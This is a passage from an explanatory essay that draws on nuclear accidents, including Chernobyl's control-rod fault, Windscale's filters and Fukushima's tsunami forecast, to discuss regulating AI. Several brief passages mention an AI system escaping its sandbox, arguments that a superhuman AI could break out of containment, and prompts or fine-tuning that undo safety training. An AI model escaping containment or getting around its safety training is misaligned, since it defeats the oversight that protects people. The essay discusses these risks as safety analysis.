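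Some faults, such as a corroded part, don't start an accident by themselves. For these, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page gives the thresholds for both kinds of event: one in a million for a precursor, one in 10,000 for an important precursor and one in 1,000 for a significant one.

The best-known significant precursor also occurred at Davis-Besse. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the coolant. The NRC later estimated that this and other defects at the plant had raised the chance of core damage over the preceding year by about 6 in 1,000.

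To see how analysts calculate such a figure, suppose, using invented numbers, that the lining had a 3 in 100 chance of bursting during the year. If emergency cooling then had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the added risk would be 0.03 × 0.01, or 3 in 10,000. But Davis-Besse also had a filter that debris from a burst could have clogged, cutting off the recirculating water. If that raised the chance of cooling failure to 1 in 5, the added risk would be 0.03 × 0.2, or 60 in 10,000. An inspector who assessed each defect separately could have missed this increase, which is why analysts assess all the faults present at the same time together, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

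The hole had taken years to form. In late 2001 the NRC wanted the lid inspected by the end of the year, because lids at similar plants had cracked. The owner, FirstEnergy, planned to refuel on 30 March 2002, and they agreed that the plant would shut down on 16 February. FirstEnergy's staff had expected cracks eventually, but thought older plants would get them first. The NRC replied that the company's attitude had been that cracking "can't happen", Nuclear Engineering International reported.

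The precursor figure came after all this, so it did not hasten the inspection, but it can make a near miss hard to dismiss. The NRC set a target of no significant precursors in any year, and it reports them to Congress. In a later review of a decade with 149 recorded precursors, the NRC still listed the 2002 case as the most recent significant one.

The analysts estimated 2.3 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years from 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979. For 1980 and 1981, they estimated 0.16, about a fourteenth as much. These figures from the programme's early years are less reliable than they look. The earlier period includes the accident itself, so its estimate does not count as a prediction of it. Sattison also warns against reading long-term trends into the reports, because the methods changed so often.

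The method depends on plants reporting events consistently and honestly. American law requires them to report such events, NRC inspectors work at every plant, and Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". The method also depends on knowing roughly how often each safeguard fails. Anyone rating AI incidents in the same way would have difficulty estimating those rates.

### Companies that inspect one another

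The utilities themselves responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. Teams that include engineers from other utilities visit each station about every two years, watch the crews at work and rate the plant. The ratings are confidential, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premium. The institute also circulates reports of faults, which Babcock & Wilcox had failed to do with its nine stuck valves.

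Companies accept this from one another because the public does not distinguish between them. If an accident cost the plant's owner $1 billion and each of 40 other utilities $100 million in new rules and lost confidence, the owner would bear only a fifth of the total. It would therefore have too little reason to prevent the accident, and the other 40 would have good reason to inspect its plant. David Victor, whose proposal for an AI version of the institute appeared in September 2026, told KPBS that the firms were "all hostages of each other". The political scientist Joseph Rees used the phrase as the title of his 1994 history of the institute.

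In the Los Angeles Times, Victor separates two jobs of regulation, learning about new risks and imposing rules and penalties. The institute does the first, and he wants AI companies to set up a body that does the same, starting with a few large firms working in the United States and expanding later. He thinks Anthropic's plan for evaluators embedded inside companies comes close but lacks independence. He expects companies to be reluctant to lend their best engineers or expose trade secrets. He would pay the inspectors well enough to make the job a career.

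Akhil Bhardwaj, a management scholar, made a similar case in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* in October 2026. He calls government regulation essential but asks whether companies can act before they lose credibility. He too describes AI firms as hostages of one another, but in a different sense. If one firm pushes ahead recklessly, he writes, the others may feel compelled to follow. A utility that saw a neighbour running its reactor badly had a reason to stop it and no reason to imitate it. AI companies may have reasons to do both, and the urge to keep up could be stronger.

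The utilities organised only after a meltdown. Neither the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse nor nine stuck valves had led them to do so. Victor sees the same problem with AI and doubts that any incident so far is serious enough to bring about strong self-regulation.

The institute has also always worked alongside a government regulator. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, its inspectors criticised the management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute's criticism carried weight only after that, and the utility's chief executive left the following year. Victor told KPBS that nearly all successful self-regulation has happened with a government ready to step in. He considers the lack of such a threat in Washington a huge risk, and that lack makes his own proposal less likely to work.

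The institute's effect on safety is hard to separate from that of the NRC's requirements. The estimated risk of core damage had already dropped in 1980 and 1981, when the institute was barely running and the NRC was ordering changes to plants and procedures. Peer inspection also missed the hole that acid was eating through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, even though the institute's teams visited while it was forming. The NRC's resident inspectors missed it too.

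American utilities in 1979 mostly sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, so a utility could warn another about a faulty valve without losing customers. Utilities also bought their reactors from a handful of manufacturers and ran the same designs for decades, so a visiting engineer knew what a well-run plant looked like. AI companies compete for the same customers and replace their models every few months. Victor concedes that the nuclear experience is mainly about the risks of operating a technology, and that we should look to other industries to learn about the risks of inventing one.

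Competition threatens the institute's sharing of fault reports less than the rest of its work. An AI company that learns how a rival's system escaped its sandbox can check its own sandbox the same day, even if the two companies disagree about how fast to build the next model.

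## Chernobyl, 1986: a design fault known to its designers

Bert Dunn's warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The institutes that developed the reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had stronger evidence of a worse fault. Pressing the shutdown button could raise the reactor's power. Physicists measured this effect in late 1983, partly on the reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986, and one of the institutes soon warned that it was extremely dangerous. The crew on duty the night of the explosion did not know about it.

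The fullest account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known to engineers as INSAG-7, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group revised its first conclusions. It includes a report by a Soviet commission, chaired by Nikolai Shteynberg, that compared the reactor's design with the safety rules of its day.

### Steam and control rods

In an RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, water flows through tubes in a large stack of graphite. The graphite slows the neutrons, so the water is needed only to carry heat away. But the water also absorbs some neutrons, so boiling raises k, as in the Chalk River accident of 1952. In most other power reactors, boiling lowers k.

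In steady operation, each extra 1% of the coolant's volume that turned to steam raised k by 0.0002 to 0.00025. An increase of about 30 percentage points could use up the margin of 0.0065 between criticality and prompt criticality. Fuel absorbs more neutrons as it heats up, which usually prevented this.

The effect depended on how a plant managed its fuel. A new core contained extra absorbers. With 211 of them in place at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, losing all the water would have lowered k slightly. The designers let plants remove absorbers as the fuel burned up, to get more energy from it. With 32 left, losing all the water would have raised k by five times the margin.

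The control rods also had a fault. Most had about 4.5 metres of graphite below the absorbing part, to keep water out of the channel when operators withdrew the rod. When a rod was fully out, its graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started to move down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so k rose in the lower part of the core while the absorber was only beginning to enter the top.

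The danger depended on how many rods the operators had pulled fully out. Plant staff expressed the rods remaining in the core, including those partly inserted, as an equivalent number of full rods. Research after the accident showed that with about 30 left, the shutdown system lowered k strongly. With 15, the minimum the operating rules allowed, it lowered k by less than the margin of 0.0065 in the first six seconds. With 7, it raised k for the first eight seconds. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

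### The night of the test

The crew wanted to find out whether a turbine spinning down after a power failure could keep the cooling pumps running briefly. The plant should have checked this before the reactor entered service in December 1983.

Operators began lowering the power at about 1 a.m. on 25 April. By 4 a.m. they had reached half power, but at 2 p.m. the grid controller in Kiev asked them to pause, and they could not resume until 11:10 p.m. The delay affected the amount of xenon in the core. Xenon is a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons strongly. A running reactor destroys xenon about as fast as it forms. After a cut in power, xenon keeps forming for hours while fewer neutrons are available to destroy it.

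At 12:28 a.m., as the crew switched between automatic control systems, the reactor's power fell from 500 megawatts of heat to about 30. The commission could not establish exactly why. More xenon built up, and the operators withdrew rods to make up for the neutrons it absorbed. The test plan called for 700 megawatts, but the operators reached only 200, about 6% of full power, and went ahead with the test.

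The operators had the equivalent of about eight rods left in the core, although the rules required an immediate shutdown at 15. They probably did not know this, because the computer that calculated the figure was some 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to do so. The plan also called for running two extra pumps. With so little power and so much flow, the water entering the core was only 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power could fill the lower core with steam.

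At 1:23:04 the crew shut off steam to the turbine. Four of the eight pumps slowed, and for 36 seconds nothing required anyone to intervene. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button; the commission never established why. Three seconds later, alarms showed the power climbing too high and too fast. Fuel in the lower core overheated and burst its tubes, water flashed to steam, and k rose further, past prompt criticality. The pressure lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover and jammed the rods about halfway in. Nuclear Engineering International gives estimates of the peak between 140 and 400 times full power.

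Engineers still disagree about what started the surge. World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* gives two explanations: the slowing pumps let water boil at the bottom of the core, or the shutdown rods themselves raised k. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer whom a Soviet court imprisoned for his part in the accident, rejected the first, arguing in Nuclear Engineering International that the flow fell by only 10% and that the automatic regulator compensated. Shteynberg's commission also found no rise in power before somebody pressed the shutdown button. The institutes had known about both faults, and the advisory group left the matter open because either could have destroyed the reactor.

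### What the institutes knew

On 30 November 1975, a fuel channel at the first Leningrad reactor broke up and radioactive material escaped. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. But the ministry responsible for the reactor's design set up a commission. In May 1976, the commission recorded the view of the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, that RBMKs needed an additional, faster shutdown system to counter the effect of steam. Ten years later, RBMKs still didn't have one. Nobody told the people in charge of running RBMKs the real causes of the Leningrad accident.

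In 1980 NIKIET, the institute that had designed the reactor, listed the conditions that made it less stable, including a high flow of coolant, heavily used fuel and few control rods in the core. NIKIET also found that at low power the reaction could concentrate in one region. All of these conditions were present on the night of the accident.

Physicists observed the rod effect in November and December 1983, while starting up the Ignalina reactor in Lithuania and Chernobyl's fourth unit. In a letter of 23 December, the Kurchatov Institute wrote that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power might raise k, and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. Specialists proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting the number of rods that operators could withdraw completely.

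In February 1984, NIKIET told all the RBMK plants that it intended to let them fully withdraw no more than 150 of the 211 control rods and to require the rest to be at least half a metre into the core. Nobody wrote this limit into the operating rules. It might not have been strict enough anyway, since the commission estimated that it would have allowed a reactor to run with the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core.

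The designers therefore knew that the fault existed but not how bad it could get. They had once calculated that an RBMK would shut itself down if it lost all its water, but calculations from 1980 onwards showed that its power would rise uncontrollably. They had measured the steam effect only in reactors running above half power. The three-dimensional models they needed for a proper safety analysis became available only shortly before the accident.

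### Why the changes waited

According to the IAEA's advisory group, many people in the industry apparently believed that the conditions in which the rod effect mattered would never arise. Nobody had done the analysis needed to justify this belief.

Electricity production also took priority over safety. The control system's designers rejected the usual rapid shutdown in most emergencies because RBMKs supplied so much of the electricity on their grids. Staff bonuses and penalties depended on meeting production plans. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry that had designed the reactor, and no organisation was responsible for a plant's safety as a whole.

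The operating rules set a minimum number of rods, but plant staff thought its purpose was to keep the power evenly spread across the core and did not know that the shutdown system depended on it. The commission thought the designers had failed to grasp how serious the consequences of an operator's mistake could be. It added that openly treating the rod count as a condition for a safe shutdown would have meant admitting that people were doing a job the law assigned to equipment.

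The precaution would have been fairly cheap. Within six weeks of the accident, officials announced that every RBMK would get 30 extra absorbers, keep at least 30 control rods' worth of absorption in the core, and have new stops to hold the rods at least 1.2 metres in. The absorbers made the fuel less economical, which is why plants had taken them out. But moving the stops would have been worth it even if an accident had seemed very unlikely in 1984.

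### Two reports and two verdicts

On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who headed the Kurchatov Institute's group on RBMK safety, wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov. Volkov blamed the design of the core and the rods, not the operators, and by 9 May he had written to the country's leaders as well. In June, Aleksandrov, whose institute had been responsible for the science behind the reactor, chaired two meetings of a scientific council that attributed the accident entirely to the operators.

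That August, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the main cause was an extremely improbable combination of rule violations. Their account acknowledged the steam effect, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported at the time, but it left out the fault in the rods. The advisory group found the account plausible and used it as the basis for its first report, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1.

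Some Western analysts then found from the published data that steam alone could hardly have produced so violent a surge. They looked for another mechanism and found one in the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987, and in 1992 the advisory group withdrew several of its accusations against the crew.

| INSAG-1, 1986 | INSAG-7, 1992 |
|---|---|
| The rules forbade running below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, though it should have |
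| Disconnecting the emergency cooling broke the rules | The chief engineer could authorise it, and did; it did not affect the accident |
| An automatic shutdown that the crew blocked would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| The crew had too few rods in the core | Confirmed, and more dangerous than the group had realised |

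The commission also showed that a crew could have reached much the same state without breaking a rule. If a reactor at full power with the equivalent of 26 control rods in the core had automatically cut back to 200 or 300 megawatts, xenon could have brought that number below 15 in about an hour. Any attempt to shut down the reactor could then have caused the same accident. This contradicts the Soviet claim that the accident required an extremely improbable combination of violations.

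The IAEA's second report still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was far from the planned state. The advisory group used the word "reprehensible" both for this and for the designers' failure to remove a fault they had long known about.

### Did knowledge fail, or did nobody use it?

Yudkowsky and Soares use reactors, and Chernobyl in particular, to illustrate four difficulties: events can happen too fast for people to react, the margin for error can be narrow, a process can amplify itself, and operating conditions can bring unforeseen complications. According to Kraus's review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), they apply this to AI by arguing that a relatively small change could let a superhuman system quickly break out of containment.

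Chernobyl illustrates all four dangers: speed, a narrow margin, feedback and complications. The alarms sounded three seconds after an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the control rods needed another 15 seconds to go all the way in. Steam could raise k, the neutron multiplication factor, by several times the margin, and more power made more steam. Xenon and uneven power across the core made the reactor even harder to control. According to an online essay that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Fermi avoided many such complications by running his pile at very low power. A commercial reactor has to run at much higher power to make money.

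The accident gives weaker support to their view that these difficulties defeat even people who understand their machine, because the crew did not understand the reactor. The designers knew much more, but even after years of running RBMKs they had underestimated the steam effect. In the early 1990s, three Soviet computer models still gave surges of 3.5, 9 and about 80 times the starting power, and none reproduced the runaway that the instruments had recorded. These specialists were struggling with known physics and a reactor they had designed. AI developers have much less theory to work with, so they should not be confident of predicting how their systems will fail.

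Kraus replies that analogies can mislead, especially for a technology with no clear precedent. He also asks why there should be a sharp divide between AI systems weak enough to study safely and those powerful enough to end human control. Without one, developers could use each generation to make the next one safer. The rod fault supports him, since a harmless start-up test revealed it more than two years before the accident, but the steam effect supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because measurements above half power gave little idea of how the reactor would behave at 6%. Testing weaker AI systems will therefore help most with dangers that already appear in them in mild form.

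### An unusual reactor

Defenders of nuclear power reply that the RBMK was an outlier, because most other power reactors have negative feedback and full containment. The RBMK had only partial containment, and the space around its core could withstand the steam from two broken fuel channels. The commission said there was too little research to tell whether full containment would have made much difference at Chernobyl.

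In 1967 Soviet planners compared three reactor types for the Chernobyl site and rated the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds. They approved a gas-cooled design the following year, but switched to the RBMK in 1969 because its equipment was easier to get. The third candidate, a WWER, cooled its core with pressurised water, as many Western reactors do, and its operators could safely withdraw all the control rods.

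The engineers' reply is right about reactors, so we can learn little from Chernobyl about the danger of a modern pressurised-water plant. Engineers can distinguish the two kinds of reactor by measuring whether k rises or falls as the water boils. The reply is less reassuring about AI, because developers have no similar measurement for determining which kind of system they are building.

The fault was also fixable once officials admitted it. Plants added 80 to 90 absorbers to each core and kept more control rods in it, which reduced the effect of losing all the water from about five times the margin to about equal to it. They began switching to richer fuel to make up for the absorbers. New rods left no water below the graphite, and faster drives cut the time to insert them fully from 18 seconds to 12. Every RBMK also got 24 special rods that could enter the core in under 2.5 seconds, much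 like the system the Kurchatov Institute had asked for in 1976. The control room now displayed the rod count, and the rules banned steady running below 700 megawatts.

These changes kept the reactors in service. RBMKs produced 48% of the Soviet Union's nuclear electricity in 1990, so closing them all would have been far more expensive than repairing them. The oldest six still lacked the reinforced compartments that later units had.

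Secrecy doesn't fully explain the failure. It hid the causes of the Leningrad accident and misled the Vienna meeting, but NIKIET's 1984 letter went to every RBMK plant, and nothing happened. Babcock & Wilcox also failed to pass on Dunn's warning, in a country with a free press and an independent regulator. In both cases somebody had to turn a specialist's finding into an instruction, and nobody had both the authority and a strong enough reason to do it.

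### Safety built in from the start

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) draw another lesson from Chernobyl in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They argue that early engineers built reactors with inherent weaknesses and relied on safety devices to contain them, until the devices failed in exceptional circumstances. They see the same pattern in AI. Developers first train a language model to predict text from a huge, varied collection, which gives it most of its abilities, and only then train it to behave well. Users can often get around this later training with a clever prompt, and further training for a harmless purpose can accidentally undo it.

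Aydin and colleagues would instead "raise" models by rewriting the text used in the first stage of training. A single narrator would read *Moby Dick*, take lessons from a trusted teacher and talk with family and friends, starting with simple subjects. The text would convey good values from the first word. They hope a model's values and abilities would become so entangled that nobody could easily remove the values and keep the abilities. Existing AI models would do the rewriting, because there is far too much text for people to rewrite.

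They report no experiments of their own but cite encouraging early work that used human preferences in the first stage of training. They accept that somebody would have to choose the values, that companies may prefer a model they can adapt to any purpose, and that the method might be only one more layer of protection.

At Chernobyl, the shutdown rods probably added to the power surge they were supposed to stop. Engineers afterwards made the core itself more stable and installed a better shutdown system, so the repairs aren't evidence for relying on built-in safety alone.

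Engineers can measure a reactor's built-in safety, and after 1986 they measured the steam effect at every operating RBMK. A researcher could test for built-in safety in AI by raising one model, training another in the usual way, and then putting the same effort into retraining both to do harm. If the raised model became harmful just as easily as the other and kept all its abilities, its safety would not be built in.

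Success would also make mistakes harder to remove. Aydin and colleagues want the rewriting model to pass its values on to the new one, so an unnoticed flaw in the first could become deep-rooted in the second.

Built-in safety can also be lost over time. In a new RBMK core, losing the water would have lowered k, as it should, but the plants removed this protection when they took out the absorbers to save fuel. An AI company that keeps retraining a raised model for new customers could remove the model's built-in safety in the same way, so it would need to test for that after every change.

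## Windscale and Fukushima: one precaution taken, one put off

The warnings before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led to nothing. In Britain in the late 1940s, a laboratory director acted on a similar warning, although the builders thought him foolish. Sixty years later, managers at a Japanese utility received a calculation that a tsunami could flood one of their plants, and asked for more research. In both cases, somebody had to decide, using evidence that was partly wrong, whether to pay for protection against an accident that had not happened.

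### Cockcroft's follies

The British government built two reactors, called piles, at Windscale on the north-west coast of England to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. Each was a huge block of graphite with uranium fuel in channels running through it. Fans blew air through the channels to cool the fuel, and the air left through a tall chimney. The piles had no containment, so if the fuel caught fire, the same air would carry radioactive material over the countryside.

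Terence Price, a physicist on the project, had been calculating what such a fire would do. One objection to filtering the air was that two tons of it went up the chimney every second. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Price took his fears to John Dunworth, who was responsible for the reactors at the Harwell research laboratory, and those fears reached the laboratory's director, Sir John Cockcroft. Cockcroft then went to the United States and came back convinced that the piles needed filters.

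By then the chimneys were too far along for filters to go at the base. Workers had to assemble them on the ground and winch them to the top, which was difficult and expensive, according to the University of Manchester's *Sir John Cockcroft*. The staff of Sir Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of building the piles, called the filters "Cockcroft's follies".

Cockcroft's own reason may have been mistaken. In America he had heard that radioactive particles had been found around the air-cooled reactor at Oak Ridge, and he assumed they had come out of its chimney. By later accounts, they came from a chemical plant on the same site. If so, they were not evidence that a pile would release particles in normal operation. But Price's argument did not depend on Oak Ridge. He had asked what would happen if a pile caught fire, as one later did.

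### The fire of October 1957

Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of position, which stores energy in the material. If the energy builds up for too long, it can escape suddenly as heat. The operators at Windscale therefore released it from time to time by warming the graphite until the atoms slipped back into place. EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation* explains that operating errors during one of these planned releases, in October 1957, let part of Pile No. 1 overheat. On 10 October, workers looked into the channels and saw fuel glowing red.

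The fans meant to cool the fuel were feeding the fire, and carbon dioxide failed to put it out. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, then turned to water, although water on burning metal can produce hydrogen and cause an explosion. Lowry (2017), drawing on the transcript of the official inquiry, writes that no other choice was left. Makeshift hoses poured water into the pile for thirty hours, and the fire went out after Tuohy also had the air shut off.

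How much the filters caught is uncertain. The pile's few instruments recorded little of use, so Garland and Wakeford (2007), in *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*, estimated the releases from traces in the environment, as earlier researchers had. Ragheb, in course notes on nuclear accidents, says the filters held half of the strontium and caesium, which travelled as particles, but did not stop the iodine. Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl* says they trapped roughly 90% of the escaping radioactive material.

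About 20,000 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, more than a thousand times the amount released at Three Mile Island. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the authorities could deal with the main danger by stopping milk sales in the area for six weeks, after which less than 3% of the iodine remained. They could not have waited for the caesium to decay, because it takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity. The filters therefore worked best against the material that would have contaminated the land longest.

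Estimates of the harm also vary. Britain's radiological protection board estimated about 30 deaths from cancer, while Wikipedia's *Windscale fire* gives 240 additional cases, of which 100 to 240 were fatal. Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007) reports that a reanalysis that year doubled the estimated release and added several dozen cancers to the estimate. All these figures come from multiplying estimated doses by an assumed risk, since nobody can identify the victims.

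In a 2016 study, researchers counted actual cases of thyroid cancer and found no clear excess from the fire, according to Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power. People in Cumbria who were under 20 at the time of the fire had slightly more thyroid cancer than people in the rest of England, but so did Cumbrians born between 1959 and 1963, too late to be exposed to the iodine.

So nobody can say how many lives the filters saved. But they did not have to save many to be worthwhile, because they added expense and awkward building work to the project without stopping Britain from getting its plutonium.

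### Ten metres above the sea

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built Fukushima Daiichi on Japan's Pacific coast in the 1960s and 1970s. Its engineers planned for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, based on waves from Chile that reached a nearby port in 1960. They cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres for the main buildings of the first four reactors. This put the buildings nearly 7 metres above the design tsunami, which seemed a generous margin. They placed the seawater pumps lower, at 4 metres.

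In February 2002 a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. Users chose the past tsunami that had affected a site most, reconstructed the earthquake that caused it, and varied the earthquake's details to allow for error. TEPCO applied the method and raised the tsunami height in its design to 5.7 metres. The method included no large earthquake source in the deep trench off Fukushima, where none was on record.

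Five months later, the government's earthquake research headquarters published a long-term assessment that did allow for one. In 1896 an earthquake further north, off Sanriku, had caused a catastrophic tsunami. The headquarters wrote that a similar earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, with a probability of about 20% in the next 30 years.

In 2006 the nuclear regulator told utilities to check their plants against a new earthquake guide, and TEPCO asked an affiliated company to work out what the long-term assessment meant for Fukushima Daiichi. The affiliate modelled the 1896 fault as if it lay off Fukushima, using the civil engineers' method. It calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres on the south-east side of the site, and TEPCO received the result around April 2008. The water would be about 2.6 metres deep beside Unit 4's reactor building, according to the Supreme Court of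 Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022).

TEPCO's staff looked into countermeasures. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided not to build anything yet and asked the civil engineers' society to study whether the long-term assessment was right. The company gave the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

### From flood to meltdown

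The earthquake of 11 March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.0, the largest on record in Japan. The control rods stopped the chain reaction in Units 1 to 3, which were running, and Unit 4 was already shut down for inspection. The earthquake also cut off outside power, so the plant needed its emergency diesel generators to keep pumping water through the cores, which were still producing decay heat.

The generators and their switchgear were in the main buildings. Less than an hour after the earthquake, seawater covered almost the whole site, up to 5.5 metres deep, and entered the buildings. It disabled the emergency power supply for all four reactors. In Units 1 and 2 it also disabled the batteries, which left the operators without instruments. Unit 3's batteries kept some emergency cooling going until they ran down.

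The water in the three reactors then boiled away, as in the accident the American specialists had feared in the 1970s, though no pipe had broken. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel tubes blew apart the Unit 1 building on 12 March and the Unit 3 building on 14 March. All three cores melted. According to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, they left about 880 tons of fuel debris, and a robotic arm had recovered only a few grams of it by 2025.

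The forecast had been right that the site could flood, but wrong about the earthquake and about where the water would come from.

| | 2008 calculation | 11 March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami magnitude of the earthquake | About 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Water over the east side of the site | None | Yes |
| Water over the south-east side | Yes | Yes |
| Greatest depth near the main buildings | About 2.6 m | About 5.5 m |

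An earthquake 0.9 higher in magnitude releases more than twenty times the energy. The seismologists had expected a repeat of the 1896 earthquake in one narrow zone near the trench. Instead, several zones broke together over an area about 450 kilometres long.

### Onagawa

The Onagawa plant, north of Fukushima, was closer to the source of the earthquake, and the tsunami there was about 13 metres high. Its reactors shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it 14.8 metres above the sea because Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president who sat on the planning committee in the late 1960s, had insisted on that height. The company's first survey of historical records had suggested a tsunami of only about 3 metres, and by some accounts other committee members thought 12 metres would be enough.

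The earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by about a metre, which left the site less than a metre above the tsunami. A site built at 12 metres would have flooded. Onagawa was also lucky that one of its five outside power lines survived.

Hirai came from the region, knew its stories of ancient floods and distrusted the written record, but he had no calculation showing a 13-metre tsunami. In the 1960s, someone at Fukushima with the same instinct could have left more of the bluff in place at little cost beyond that of pumping cooling water higher. By 2008 the reactors already stood at 10 metres, and TEPCO could only build protection around them.

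Onagawa is famous only because the flood came, and safety margins that are never tested get little attention. But a high site helps against water from any direction, unlike a wall built to a particular forecast. Cockcroft's filters didn't depend on a particular forecast either, so it mattered little that he may have misunderstood what happened at Oak Ridge.

### TEPCO's defence

TEPCO's managers argued that the 15.7-metre figure was only as reliable as the long-term assessment behind it, which seismologists disputed. The Supreme Court of Japan's *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025), which ended the criminal case against them, sets out the reasons for doubting the assessment. The headquarters had treated the whole trench as one zone because it could not rule out an earthquake in any part, but it had no positive evidence of one off Fukushima. In 2003 it rated its confidence in both the location and the probability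 as somewhat low. The civil engineers had drawn their zones quite differently, and neither the nuclear regulators nor the local authorities responsible for disaster planning had fully adopted the assessment.

These are real weaknesses, and it was reasonable to ask specialists to resolve them, but much less reasonable to keep running the plant with no added protection in the meantime. Although it was unclear how likely a large tsunami was, nobody seriously doubted what would happen if one reached the generators. In 2012, the independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa reported that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that water reaching the level of the site could cut off all power.

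Kurokawa called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen and prevented. His commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Later that year a reform group within the company admitted that managers had feared new safety measures would cast doubt on the existing plants and encourage lawsuits. Forty years earlier, Joseph Hendrie had given much the same reason for rejecting Hanauer's advice on containment.

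### What the courts decided

Japanese judges have examined these facts for a decade without agreeing on them. By September 2020, trial courts had ruled on the state's liability in 13 group lawsuits, finding it liable in seven and not liable in six, according to the Chunichi Shimbun's *国の責任、二審初認定 原発被災訴訟、仙台高裁「東電の規制怠る」* (2020). The table gives the main rulings.

| Court | Defendant | Was the tsunami foreseeable? | Result |
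|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima District Court, 2017 | State and company | Yes | Both liable |
| Sendai High Court, 2020 | State and company | Yes | Both liable |
| Tokyo High Court, 2021 | State and company | Not by the state | Company liable |
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | State | Left undecided | Not liable |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Former executives, sued by shareholders | Yes | 13.3 trillion yen in damages |
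| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Former executives, criminal charges | Not as a realistic possibility | Acquittals upheld |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Former executives, sued by shareholders | No | Damages overturned |

The long-term assessment was at the centre of most of these cases. The judges in Fukushima held that the state and the company could have used it to foresee a huge tsunami, as The Japan Times' *Government, Tepco ordered to pay ¥500 million in damages for Fukushima disaster* (2017) reported. In 2021 the Tokyo High Court held that the state could not have foreseen one, because the assessment conflicted with what the civil engineers had published the year it came out, according to Jiji Press' *福島第1原発事故、国の責任否定 津波予見できず* (2021).

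The Supreme Court avoided the question in 2022 by holding that the accident would probably have happened even if the state had ordered protection in time. It reasoned that TEPCO would have built a sea wall to suit the calculated tsunami, while the real one was far larger and also came over the east side. The court added that before 2011 the industry had not generally thought sea walls alone were insufficient. The decision was 3 to 1. The dissenting judge, Mamoru Miura, argued that the state should have required watertight buildings as well. His objection is strong, and the American court that ruled against the tugboat owner in 1932 had likewise refused to accept common practice as a defence.

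A month later the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the judges found "considerable scientific reliability" in the long-term assessment because the country's leading researchers had compiled it. The judges called Muto's decision to delay "unforgivable". According to the Taipei Times (2025), the shareholders had argued that even an emergency power source on higher ground could have prevented the disaster.

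But both 2025 rulings favored the executives. The criminal charges concerned 44 deaths, mostly of patients and elderly people whom the authorities had to move from hospitals and care homes. Prosecutors had declined to bring the case, but a citizens' panel forced it to trial. The criminal-law scholar Maeda called the case borderline in *東電原発事故刑事控訴審* (2023). On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the acquittals of Muto and his superior, Ichiro Takekuro. Three months later the Tokyo High Court overturned the shareholders' award, finding that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025).

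TEPCO itself still has to pay the evacuees, because Japanese law makes nuclear plant operators liable for accidents even when they are not at fault. In September 2026, an Osaka court ordered the company to compensate some of them but again cleared the state (Zhang, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*). *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (Caixin, 2026) reports that TEPCO lost again the following month, when, by the latest count, more than 22,600 people had still not returned home.

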